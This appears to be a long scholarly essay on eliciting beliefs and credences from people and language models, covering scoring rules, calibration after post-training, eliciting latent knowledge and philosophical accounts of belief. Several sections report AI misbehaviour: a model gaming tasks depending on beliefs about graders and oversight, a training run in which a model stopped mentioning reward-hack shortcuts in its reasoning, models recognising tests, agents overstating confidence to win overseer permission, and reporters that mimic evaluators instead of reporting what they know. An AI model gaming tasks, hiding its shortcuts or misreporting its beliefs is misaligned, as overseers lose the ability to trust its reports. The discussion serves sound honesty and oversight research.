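Every student read that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning. One group also saw how each possible report would change the two chances of winning. That group gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% in a group that didn't see these numbers. When the true odds weren't 50–50, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and more than half of the informed group's false reports lay between the true odds and 50%. Another group started without the numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning it had earned. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

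The payoffs explain why students' reports tend towards 0.5. When red has a probability of 0.8, an honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. A report of 0.7 gives 91% and 51%. The second pair may look better to a student, since it adds 15 points if the urn is blue and loses 5 if it is red. But red is four times as likely as blue, so the overall chance falls from 84% to 83%. A report of 0.5 guarantees a 75% chance, and a few students wrote afterwards that they had stayed at or near it for that reason.

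Danz and colleagues gave another group a calculator that worked out the overall chance. That group's rate of false reports was 32.5%, still well above that of the students who saw no numbers, so trouble with the arithmetic is at most part of the explanation. They also dropped the probability question and let people choose directly among the pairs of chances. Most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance. Some may have preferred a more even pair to a slightly better one, which the theory doesn't allow for.

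The distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition and found that men were more overconfident than women when participants didn't see the payoffs in detail. When participants saw the details, the difference disappeared from their reports.

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the middle. Healy and Kagel ran new experiments with a different interface and got different results. When they asked for the probability of drawing a red ball from a jar with 12 red balls out of 20, 96.6% of individuals under the same kind of rule answered 60%. They also had pairs of participants agree on a report by chat, to see what people believed before answering. The chats showed a departure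 from a belief the pair had stated in only 8 of the 61 pairs. Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh slider made exact answers hard to enter and that the changing numbers distracted people from the question. They call their study a robustness check, not an exact replication, and the two sets of results are compatible if the display matters as much as they suspect.

Healy and Kagel also tested the improper straight-line rule, under which anyone with credence 0.6 has the best chance of winning by reporting 1. Nearly 90% of individuals still answered 60% for the jar, and so did every pair. Healy and Kagel attribute this to an apparent aversion to lying. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon of incentivized methods with simple unpaid questions, in which the theoretical advantages of the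 incentives didn't always produce better data. The scoring rule may therefore explain little of why people report honestly. Most people understand the question and habitually answer truthfully, but an experimenter can't assume that a language model does either.

### Three things called an incentive

Researchers use the word "incentive" for three things when they write about language models. One is a payoff that the prompt describes, such as "you will receive 10 points for a correct answer". Another is the reward in training, a number that the developer's software computes from the model's output and uses to adjust the weights. The third is a goal that the model has acquired and pursues across tasks, such as getting users to approve of its answers.

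A prompt can describe a payoff without anyone recording the points, and answering doesn't change the model's weights. The description can still change the answer, because the model has learned from human writing how people behave when something is at stake, and post-training has taught it to follow instructions. But the derivation above applies to an agent that cares about the score. For an agent that doesn't, no report is better than any other, much as the Zen monk's indifference to rain is consistent with any credence. A model that reports 0.7 after reading about the quadratic rule may be maximizing its expected points, imitating a careful forecaster, or writing the number it would have written anyway.

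Training rewards work even if the model doesn't care about them. The software scores many outputs and changes the model's weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Breeders similarly made greyhounds fast by selecting fast dogs, and the dogs didn't need to want to win races. Training on a proper scoring rule can likewise produce a network that writes well-calibrated probabilities even though nothing in it represents the score or aims at it.

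If a model acquired a goal, the theory of incentives would apply directly to that goal, but not necessarily to the points in the prompt. A model that aimed at approval would pursue the points only as far as they led to approval. There is some evidence that described payoffs guide certain models. *why do models task game* studies task gaming, in which a model earns credit for a task without doing it as intended. DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to do this depended causally on its beliefs about how capable the grader was and whether partial success earned points. A model whose behaviour changes with such beliefs is not just following a fixed habit, but it may not weigh points by their probabilities, as a scoring rule requires.

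### Betting with an invented currency

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), a pilot study, shows how much a described payoff can reveal about a model that the payoff may not motivate. Six language models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, then predicted whether each answer would be correct. In the control runs they predicted only yes or no. In the other runs they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, on each prediction, winning the stake if the prediction was correct and losing it otherwise. They started with a million coins and were instructed to finish with as many as possible.

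The betting models predicted correctly 81.5% of the time and the control models 79.1%, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.089). The size of the stake was much more informative.

| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The models therefore had information about their own accuracy that their yes-or-no predictions didn't express, and the stakes led them to reveal some of it. But the control models had no chance to state their confidence, so the pilot doesn't show that stakes work better than asking models how sure they are.

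The stakes are not credences either. At even odds, a stake of *s* coins on a prediction with credence *q* has an expected gain of *s*(2*q* − 1). When *q* is above 1/2, the expected gain grows in proportion to the stake, so a model maximizing its expected balance would stake the maximum on as many of its surest predictions as it could afford and one coin on each of the rest. Each round had 150 predictions, and the starting balance covered about ten maximum stakes. Most of the actual stakes were between one coin and the maximum. A cautious bettor might spread its money this way, but so might a model trained on a lot of text about prudent betting. In one round Qwen staked one coin on every prediction, so its stakes didn't show how its confidence varied.

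An observer would have to know what the coins were worth to the model to turn its stake into a credence. Other experiments avoid this by using tests that don't assume the utility is known. The pilot supports a ranking, because when one of these models stakes more, it is usually more likely to be right.

### When the best report isn't the credence

Now suppose that an agent does respond to its rewards exactly as the theory requires. It can still have good reason to report something other than its credence, if the reward depends on anything besides accuracy. Say that users like confident answers, and that a model earns a bonus of 0.2*r* on top of the quadratic score. With a credence of 0.7 its expected reward is

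−(*r* − 0.7)² − 0.21 + 0.2*r*,

which is highest at *r* = 0.8. The honest report earns −0.07 and the inflated one −0.06. The same bonus has a different effect on a different rule. Under the logarithmic rule, with natural logarithms, the best report is about 0.74. The two rules are equally proper, and without the bonus both would give 0.7. Anyone who defined the credence as the best-scoring report would have to give this agent two credences for one proposition.

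If the observer knows the size of the bonus, the distortion does little harm. Under the quadratic rule, they can subtract 0.1 from any report below 1, but a report of 1 shows only that the credence is at least 0.9. Lovén and Tarkoma consider a harder case, in which the report also decides whether an AI agent may act. Suppose its overseer wants to allow actions with at least a 60% chance of success, and permission is worth as much to the agent as 0.04 points of quadratic score. If the overseer allows every action with a report of 0.6 or more, an agent with a credence of 0.5 will report 0.6, because the exaggeration lowers its expected score by only 0.01.

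Their solution is to raise the threshold for permission until an agent with a credence below 0.6 no longer benefits from overstating it. Here that threshold is 0.8, since (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. Agents with credences between 0.6 and 0.8 then report exactly 0.8 and get permission. All others report honestly, so those above 0.8 get permission and those below 0.6 don't. The overseer makes the right decision in every case, but the reports are a poor measure of belief, because a report of 0.8 could come from a credence of 0.65 or 0.75.

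A reward can also be accurate about the wrong thing. Developers often don't know which of a model's claims are true, so they train it on graders' verdicts. Suppose that 60% of a certain class of claims are true, but they sound plausible and graders approve 90% of them. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 0.6 costs on average

0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.18,

while reporting 0.9 costs only 0.09. The best-scoring report is 0.9. The rule is still proper, but the event that it scores is approval. After such training, "90%" would be a well-calibrated forecast of what graders will say and a badly calibrated one of whether the claim is true. Replacing the graders with perfect ones would remove this distortion, though correct feedback can't guarantee honest reports either, for a reason that a formal result makes precise.

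### What post-training does to confidence

Much post-training doesn't score probabilities at all. It gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take a kind of yes-or-no question on which the available evidence favours "yes" and "yes" is right 70% of the time. If the model answers "yes" with a token probability of *t*, its average reward is

0.7*t* + 0.3(1 − *t*) = 0.3 + 0.4*t*,

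which is highest at *t* = 1. This is the straight-line rule again. Most of Healy and Kagel's participants reported 60% under it anyway, but training changes the weights in whatever direction raises the reward, and nothing like an aversion to lying holds the probability at 0.7. In practice developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which can keep *t* below 1. The effect was already visible in 2023, when OpenAI reported the calibration error of GPT-4's token probabilities on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. It was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after.

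In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues tried to improve calibration by training a model to state its confidence along with its answer. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the quadratic loss on its stated confidence in either case. It became about as accurate as a model rewarded only for correctness. Its calibration improved, including on kinds of question that weren't in the training, whereas rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse.

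This combination of rewards needs care, because the model chooses an answer and then reports how likely that answer is to be correct. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, describe how this can go wrong with human subjects. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a test question may do best by picking an obviously wrong one, because they can then be almost certain it is wrong and collect the full payment for a good forecast.

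In Damani's scheme, if an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states its confidence as *p*, it earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. But if a correct answer earned only half a point, the average would be *p*² − *p*/2. A model whose best answer had a 40% chance of being right would earn −0.04 on average by giving it, and could get 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Pęski and Stewart show that, for a single multiple-choice question, a researcher can pay for both the answer and the stated chance of being right without distorting either, but that no payment scheme can do this when the question is whether a subject's score on a whole test exceeds some cutoff.

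Better calibration makes a model's stated confidence more useful, but training could produce it in two ways. The network may already have had a credence in each answer, and training may have taught the network to report it. Or training may have built a new forecaster that predicts success from features such as the length of the question or hesitation in the reasoning. Both models would get the same score, but the second model's "70%" would not reveal any credence it held before training. A sceptic about inner credences could add that, after enough training, the forecaster's estimates are as much credences as anything else in the network, but that is a claim about what a credence is.

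### A penalty on written reasoning

The graders and bonuses in the examples above are invented, but a training run at Google put real pressure on a model's reports. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for reward hacks, the shortcuts a model takes to game tasks during training, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

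Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer during training, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which makes the penalty the likely cause of the decline. The 61% figure measures only vocabulary. The share of shortcuts that the model mentioned fell less, from 88.8% to 63.6%.

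The case shows that training can change what a model writes about its conduct without improving the conduct. A developer who penalized expressions of doubt could plausibly get a similar result with credences. The model would write "I'm only 60% sure" less often, but its errors and choices might not change. Someone who defined credence by the written number would then have to say that the penalty had made the model more confident.

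But the run didn't measure credences. A shortcut leaves traces in the solution, so Google could compare the model's reasoning with the solution itself. For a credence there may be no such record, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one. The figures also don't show that the model was hiding anything, since it may have learned to leave out certain words without representing anything as a secret. And this was a single small run that didn't contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

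### Models that recognize a test

Ramsey noticed that offering people a bet can change their opinions. A similar interference problem arises when a language model recognizes that it is being tested and answers differently for that reason. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The best model did far better than chance, though not as well as a human comparison group. *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's gaming also depended on its beliefs about oversight. Developers take the possibility seriously enough that Google's safety report has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

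Recognising an exam could change a model's answer in two ways. Suppose a model would write "70%" if a traveller asked whether Lake Ladoga is larger than Lake Onega, but "55%" if the same question appeared in what looked like an exam. Exam writers like questions whose obvious answer is wrong, so the setting is some evidence against the obvious answer, and the model may be honestly reporting a lower credence. Alternatively, post-training may have rewarded cautious answers in exams, so the model may be understating a credence that hasn't changed. The two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which has happened.

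Experimenters can protect a human bettor from interference by explaining how they set up the bet. Reassuring a model is harder, because the sentence "this is not a test" is more common in tests than in ordinary conversation, so a well-informed model that reads it in a prompt has reason to conclude that it is being tested. Researchers can instead put the question inside ordinary work, such as planning a boat trip on whichever of two lakes is larger, and check whether the model's choices fit the probability it states when asked directly. If they don't fit, researchers still have to work out whether the model holds different credences in the two settings or holds a single credence and reported it badly.

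## Why correct feedback cannot guarantee honest reports

A grader who believes plausible falsehoods teaches a model to predict the grader's verdicts instead of the truth. In 2021 three AI safety researchers argued that grading only the answers developers can check isn't enough to prevent this, because a model can earn perfect marks without reporting what it knows.

### The guarded vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its main part, a network called the predictor, receives video from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. In one of these, a thief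 might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look good.

To get that video right, the predictor must in some sense have worked out what the thief will do. This is latent knowledge, information that a system has but its ordinary answers don't reveal. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to extract it by adding a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it stays accurate in situations they can't follow.

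A reporter could do well in this training in two ways. A direct translator reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. In training, people's conclusions are right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same marks. Once the thief has put up the picture, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

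Training favours the simulator if people make mistakes in the training data, because the simulator copies those mistakes, and favours neither if they make none. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which of the two would result from training. They reject a training method if they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they want methods that still work when AI systems are far more capable than people.

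### The problem as a diagram

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using causal influence diagrams, which have a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. Some nodes describe the world, some are decisions of the agent, and one is the reward. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides. Such variables are observable for the agent, and all others are latent.

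The main example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather using a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements but isn't in the report, so it is latent for the system, which can only infer it. The developers see the same report, so sunshine is latent for them too, and the diagram can't have an arrow from sunshine to the reward. They can reward the system for agreeing with their own conclusion about sunshine, but not for being right about it.

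In this framework, an agent is a rule that gives a policy for every set of circumstances, and a policy determines how the agent answers given what it observes. The agent is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward in all circumstances. For example, if a robustly capable agent is rewarded based on the actual wind and learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero, it will stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

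Friedl and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as a second diagram with the same variables but with the agent's own probabilities. Write *P*ₐ for these probabilities and *o* for what the agent observes. An answer *y* to a question about the variable *Y* is honest if

*P*ₐ(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ *P*ₐ(*Y* = *z* | *o*) for every possible value *z*.

An answer is truthful if *y* is the actual value. A football referee who follows his linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes.

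Honesty in this sense means reporting a best guess, not a credence. An agent with credence 0.51 in sunshine and one with credence 0.99 both answer "sun" honestly. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition because chatbots mostly make plain assertions. In an appendix, they add another difference from the literature on scoring rules, which takes the agent's goals as given. Developers want training to shape those goals, so that the model still answers honestly later, when nobody is scoring it.

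### When feedback does reward honesty

Suppose a video system checks every call a referee makes, never errs, and gives him a point for each correct one. If his credence that a player is offside is 0.7, he expects 0.7 points from calling offside and 0.3 from letting play continue. He does best by making the call he thinks most likely to be correct, even if his beliefs are mistaken, so rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones.

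Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent is capable enough and its observations settle the answer, its best guess is always right, so honest and truthful answers are the same. This holds in almost all environments that meet certain conditions, which they take from an earlier theorem about what capable agents must have learned.

Random errors in the feedback needn't do harm. If the video system gets one call in ten wrong at random, calling offside earns the referee 0.66 points on average and letting play continue earns 0.34, so the honest call still scores higher. Errors the agent can predict, such as the graders' approval of plausible falsehoods, are much worse because every robustly capable agent will repeat them. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator. The human simulator in the vault is the special case in which the evaluator is a person.

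### The impossibility theorem

The theorem itself concerns an evaluator who makes no errors in training but would make some in other circumstances. For example, suppose the weather system's evaluator can see a live picture from a camera at the weather station, but the system can't. The camera works throughout training. Later it freezes on a sunny picture, and the system learns of this from a maintenance note in its report. The credences in the table are invented.

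| Circumstances | Credence that the sun is shining | Credence that the evaluator will conclude it is | Honest answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, mild and dry | 0.70 | 0.70 | sun | sun |
| Training, cold and wet | 0.10 | 0.10 | no sun | no sun |
| Later, cold and wet, camera frozen | 0.10 | 1.00 | no sun | sun |

The proof compares two goals that the system could have acquired: to say what is most probably true, and to say what the evaluator will conclude. In every training situation, the same answers are best for both goals. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in every situation therefore gets the maximum reward in training. A training method that might return any agent with the maximum reward might return this one, which becomes dishonest as soon as the camera freezes.

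Asking for probabilities wouldn't help. Friedl and colleagues prove their theorem only for single answers, but the same argument applies. During training, a system that reports its credence in the evaluator's conclusion gives the same numbers as one that reports its credence in sunshine, so the two get the same score under any proper scoring rule. After the camera freezes, the first reports 1.00 and the second 0.10.

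The theorem applies to training strategies that, for all the developers know, might return any agent that is robustly capable in training. Friedl and colleagues call such a strategy indifferent between those agents. The theorem shows that an indifferent strategy *may* produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. A method that produced an honest model 999 times in a thousand would be consistent with the theorem, so "impossibility" in the paper's title means only that honesty cannot be guaranteed.

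Training that depends only on answers may still favour one of two networks that give the same answers. The usual algorithm adjusts a network's weights in small steps from their starting values, and it may reach an honest network more easily than a simulator, or the reverse. If developers knew that it always reached the honest one, their strategy wouldn't be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply. But they would need a reason to believe this, and perfect scores in training don't provide one. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that inspect the network's activations, and it assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues admit that without this assumption it is hard even to say what an honest answer would be.

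### What the proof assumes about belief

The proof that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honest reports leaves open whether behaviour can define belief. It gives the agent a causal model from the start, separate from its answers, and counts an answer as dishonest if it departs from that model. People who define a system's beliefs by its answers deny this separation. They will say that when the camera freezes, the simulator is wrong about the sun but honest. Friedl and colleagues don't claim to have refuted them. In their appendix on AI belief, they try not to take sides between theories that identify beliefs with internal representations and theories that identify them with dispositions to behave.

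The vault example is better evidence against defining beliefs by answers. Suppose the predictor forecasts that the thief's picture will tear next week and that the camera will then show an empty pedestal. If the reporter's "yes" defined the system's belief, the system would believe that the diamond is in the room while correctly predicting what follows from its absence. It is much more natural to say that the system knows about the theft and misreports it. But the reason for saying so is the system's forecasts, which are also behaviour. The example therefore counts against defining belief by answers to direct questions, but not against defining it by everything the system does.

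An observer who sees only the answers can't tell what the system believes, just as Nora and Piet's identical choices didn't show that their credences differed. The answer "sun" could come from a system that expects sun and wants to be right, or from one that expects rain and wants to match its evaluator. Other choices could distinguish the two. Suppose the weather system also decides when a farm should dry its hay, and its developers reward it for dry hay. If it keeps the hay under cover on a day when it answers "sun", it probably doesn't expect sun.

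Researchers who would rather look inside the network face a related difficulty, raised in the post *two challenges for elk*, of telling beliefs apart from other representations. The vault's predictor may represent both the theft and what a guard would make of the video, so a reporter that reads out either one is reporting something the predictor does represent. To say which one is the belief, researchers need an account of what makes a representation a belief, and the vault example doesn't supply one.

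### Recovering beliefs from many choices

Two theorems suggest that an observer could learn a lot from an agent's choices in enough different situations. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024), who also co-wrote the impossibility paper, consider an agent that makes a single decision and knows how its circumstances have changed. They prove that if the agent decides optimally after every change of a certain kind, an observer can reconstruct from its decisions how all the variables that influence its reward depend on one another. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate.

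The method works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a system earns 1 point for correctly saying whether the sun will be visible at noon. Tell it that with probability *m* thick smoke will hide the sun, and that otherwise nothing will interfere. If the probability of visible sun without smoke is *p*, the probability is now (1 − *m*)*p*. A system that maximizes its expected points will answer "sun" until this falls below 1/2. If it switches at *m* = 0.375, then

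*p* = 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

The system has revealed a credence of 0.8 without stating a probability. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, whereas Ramsey had to work out a person's utilities first.

They also assume that the agent does well after changes to any variable in its environment, including variables it can't observe. Its decision must not affect the parts of the environment that its reward depends on, though they expect further work could remove this condition. The best decision must also depend on what the environment is like. Even then, the theorem has exceptions in environments with very finely balanced probabilities.

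Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that act on their environment and can pursue many different goals. Imagine a robot that presses a lift button with an unknown probability of working. An observer sets it a goal with two options, that the button works at most *k* times in 100 presses or that it works more than *k* times. The robot's first move commits it to one option, and a competent robot chooses the more likely one. If it chooses "more than *k*" up to *k* = 79 and "at most *k*" from 80 on, the button works about 80% of the time.

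Write *P* for the true probability and *P̂* for the observer's estimate. Suppose the agent can pursue goals with up to *n* successive steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The error then satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Long plans reveal a lot even when they often fail. For *P* = 0.8, if an agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.08 with goals of 101 steps and at most 0.008 with goals of 10,001 steps.

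This theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see all of them and reach any state from any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. It also assumes that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions about full visibility and randomness, but it requires the agent to succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. Allowing randomness matters for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

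An important exception is an agent that cares only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act optimally without any model of its environment, and that an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices. Single decisions are informative in the 2024 theorem only because the observer can see how they change as the environment changes.

### What the recovered model is a model of

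These theorems assume that the agent succeeds in the real world, and an observer recovers the real world's probabilities, so we learn little from them about an agent with false beliefs. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for such agents, which assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. The same procedure then returns the agent's model, including its mistakes. But as they point out, this variant assumes that the agent has a world model. We can therefore use it to measure an agent's beliefs, but not to show that the agent has any.

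Even the original theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, not that the agent uses one. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy the assumptions just as well as a system that reasons. Richens and colleagues therefore make no claim about what an agent knows.

The evaluation simulator shows that an observer who is wrong about a system's goal can also be wrong about its beliefs. Suppose the camera has frozen on a sunny picture and an observer tries the smoke method. The simulator answers "sun" at every value of *m*, because smoke doesn't change the picture. If the observer assumes that the simulator is trying to answer correctly, they must conclude that it expects to see the sun through thick smoke. That result is absurd enough to suggest that the observer has the goal wrong. But most evaluators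 give more sensible answers than a frozen camera would, and a system that imitated one of them would seem to have sensible beliefs, which might not be its own.

The observer also needs to see a wide range of situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. The AI has correctly learned that A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Some new patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot, Richens and Everitt construct two causal models that fit everything the AI has seen and done so far. In one, B works for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%, while in the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. The AI's behaviour so far doesn't show which model it has, or whether it has any opinion about the new patients. If it treats some of them, its choice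 will rule out one of the two models. They also prove that in other cases past behaviour does exclude some future decisions.

An observer who knows what a system is trying to achieve, and who sees it act competently in enough situations, can therefore find beliefs that its answers misstate. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns marks from a limited set of training situations, while the recovery theorems use behaviour in almost any situation the observer chooses to arrange. The recovery theorems give some support to the view that behaviour can define belief, as long as the definition covers the whole pattern of choices and there is some independent way to determine the system's goals.

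### Training that favours direct reports

Christiano and colleagues first tried to separate the two reporters with better training data. A person could operate the vault's machinery to trick people watching the video, then label what really happened. A reporter that imitated an ordinary viewer would now score worse. But a reporter that made the best inferences any human could make from the video would detect these tricks and still score perfectly. It would fail only later, when the AI system used a trick based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could extend what humans understand, but training them might cost far more than training the vault's system did.

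"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalties that depend on how a reporter computes its answers, such as a penalty on complexity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator only needs a mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours. But the mapping gets more complex as the concepts grow further apart. If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or fields, even "there is a diamond in the room" may be very complex to translate, and the simulator may be simpler.

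Christiano and colleagues think a penalty on computing time looks better, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the video. The penalty fails if the human reasoning needed in training is easy, because simulating it then takes little computation. They couldn't rule out that a cleverly chosen set of hard training questions would give the translator a lasting advantage. In a later post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano described several more proposals and gave one or two counterexamples to each.

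Penalties of this kind can distinguish reporters that give identical answers, so the impossibility theorem doesn't rule them out. The counterexamples show that these penalties might fail in some conceivable case, but not how often they would fail in practice. An engineer who wanted a reporter that is usually honest could reasonably try several together.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

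Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose changing what a system learns from. Most text records what somebody said, so software would turn the diary entry "it was sunny" into a statement that the diarist wrote this, along with the date and source. It would keep the plain form "it was sunny" for direct measurements, proofs and similar evidence, and for hypotheses whose truth nobody has observed. The predictor would learn to give each statement the probability that the data support. It would then assign separate probabilities to "the evaluator will conclude that the sun is shining" and "the sun is shining", which after the camera froze could be 1.00 and 0.10.

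Training would use a fixed dataset and never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting predictor disinterested, because it would have no stake in what happens after it answers. A separate program, which people can inspect, would decide what to do with the predictions and withhold any answer that the predictor rated too dangerous.

In many domains no direct measurement ever checks the plain statement, so it could come to be about what people say about the sun rather than the sun itself. Bengio and colleagues answer that whenever someone makes a claim, the predictor has to include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for it. A sunny day is an economical hypothesis because it explains a diary entry, a photo caption and a complaint about sunburn all at once. They present this as an assumption that needs testing. A critic could reply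 that "what most people would conclude" also explains many records at once, and explains them better wherever people share a mistake.

Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems of this kind, and they name an earlier version of Bengio's design. The theorem applies if the predictor's training favours neither reading of a plain statement, but not if economy reliably favours the reading about the sun. The disagreement is therefore about how such training would turn out. The design isn't yet detailed enough to settle this, because Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting software must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it.

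They also prove a bound on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* · *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those that do equally well in training, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. They argue that *R* is tiny because a serious catastrophe would take many coordinated errors in which the predictor understates the danger. They argue that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards such errors. These are arguments about plausible sizes, not measurements, and the bound doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse an honest predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

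Bengio and colleagues concede that their design only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge, because the network might hold beliefs that it can't express as statements, but they argue that the safety bound doesn't require a full solution. They can say this partly because they define honesty differently from Friedl and colleagues. For Bengio and colleagues, a prediction is honest if it approximates the probability that the data support and no preference about its effects has influenced it. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it agrees with the agent's own model of the world. Suppose the data support a probability of 0.10 for sunshine and the predictor reports 0.10, while something else in the network represents sunshine as likely. The report is honest by Bengio and colleagues' definition, but it meets Friedl and colleagues' definition only if that other representation isn't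 what the system believes.

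## Belief as a pattern of behaviour or as an internal state

We need an account of what makes something a belief before we can say whether a predictor believes its own report or a conflicting representation elsewhere in its network. Philosophers developed the main accounts for people and animals. Some accounts identify beliefs by the behaviour they help to predict, and others by an internal state that produces the behaviour.

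### Beliefs that make sense of behaviour

The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. He can't translate her sentences without knowing what she believes, or find out what she believes without translating them. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that she is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and works out the rest from there. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that Davidson considered this more than a useful method, because a speaker's supposed beliefs wouldn't be beliefs at all if they didn't largely fit together. David Lewis preferred a version in which the interpreter also attributes to her the errors he would have made with her evidence and training. By that principle, we should expect a model trained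 only on texts from 1850 to share the mistakes of that time.

Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals and working out what it ought to do given them. He called this the intentional stance. For example, someone playing chess against a computer can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett accepted that two sets of beliefs might predict a system's behaviour equally well but lead to different mistakes. He thought no further fact would then make one set the right one.

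Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that belief on this view requires neither consciousness nor intelligence, so very simple creatures could have beliefs. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied the view to chatbots. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, Goldstein and Lederman predict a chatbot's behaviour by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue any goals in the prompt. If it also believes that Lake Ladoga is larger than Lake Onega, anyone can predict that it will recommend Ladoga to a user who wants a boat trip on the larger lake, without repeating the billions of multiplications that produce the recommendation.

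Smolin and Wilder tested models in much this way. They conclude that attributing beliefs to highly capable models predicts their behaviour well, but that it isn't necessarily a productive way to describe early models. An interpretationist can conclude from this that some language models have beliefs which their predecessors lacked. As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that any model believes anything.

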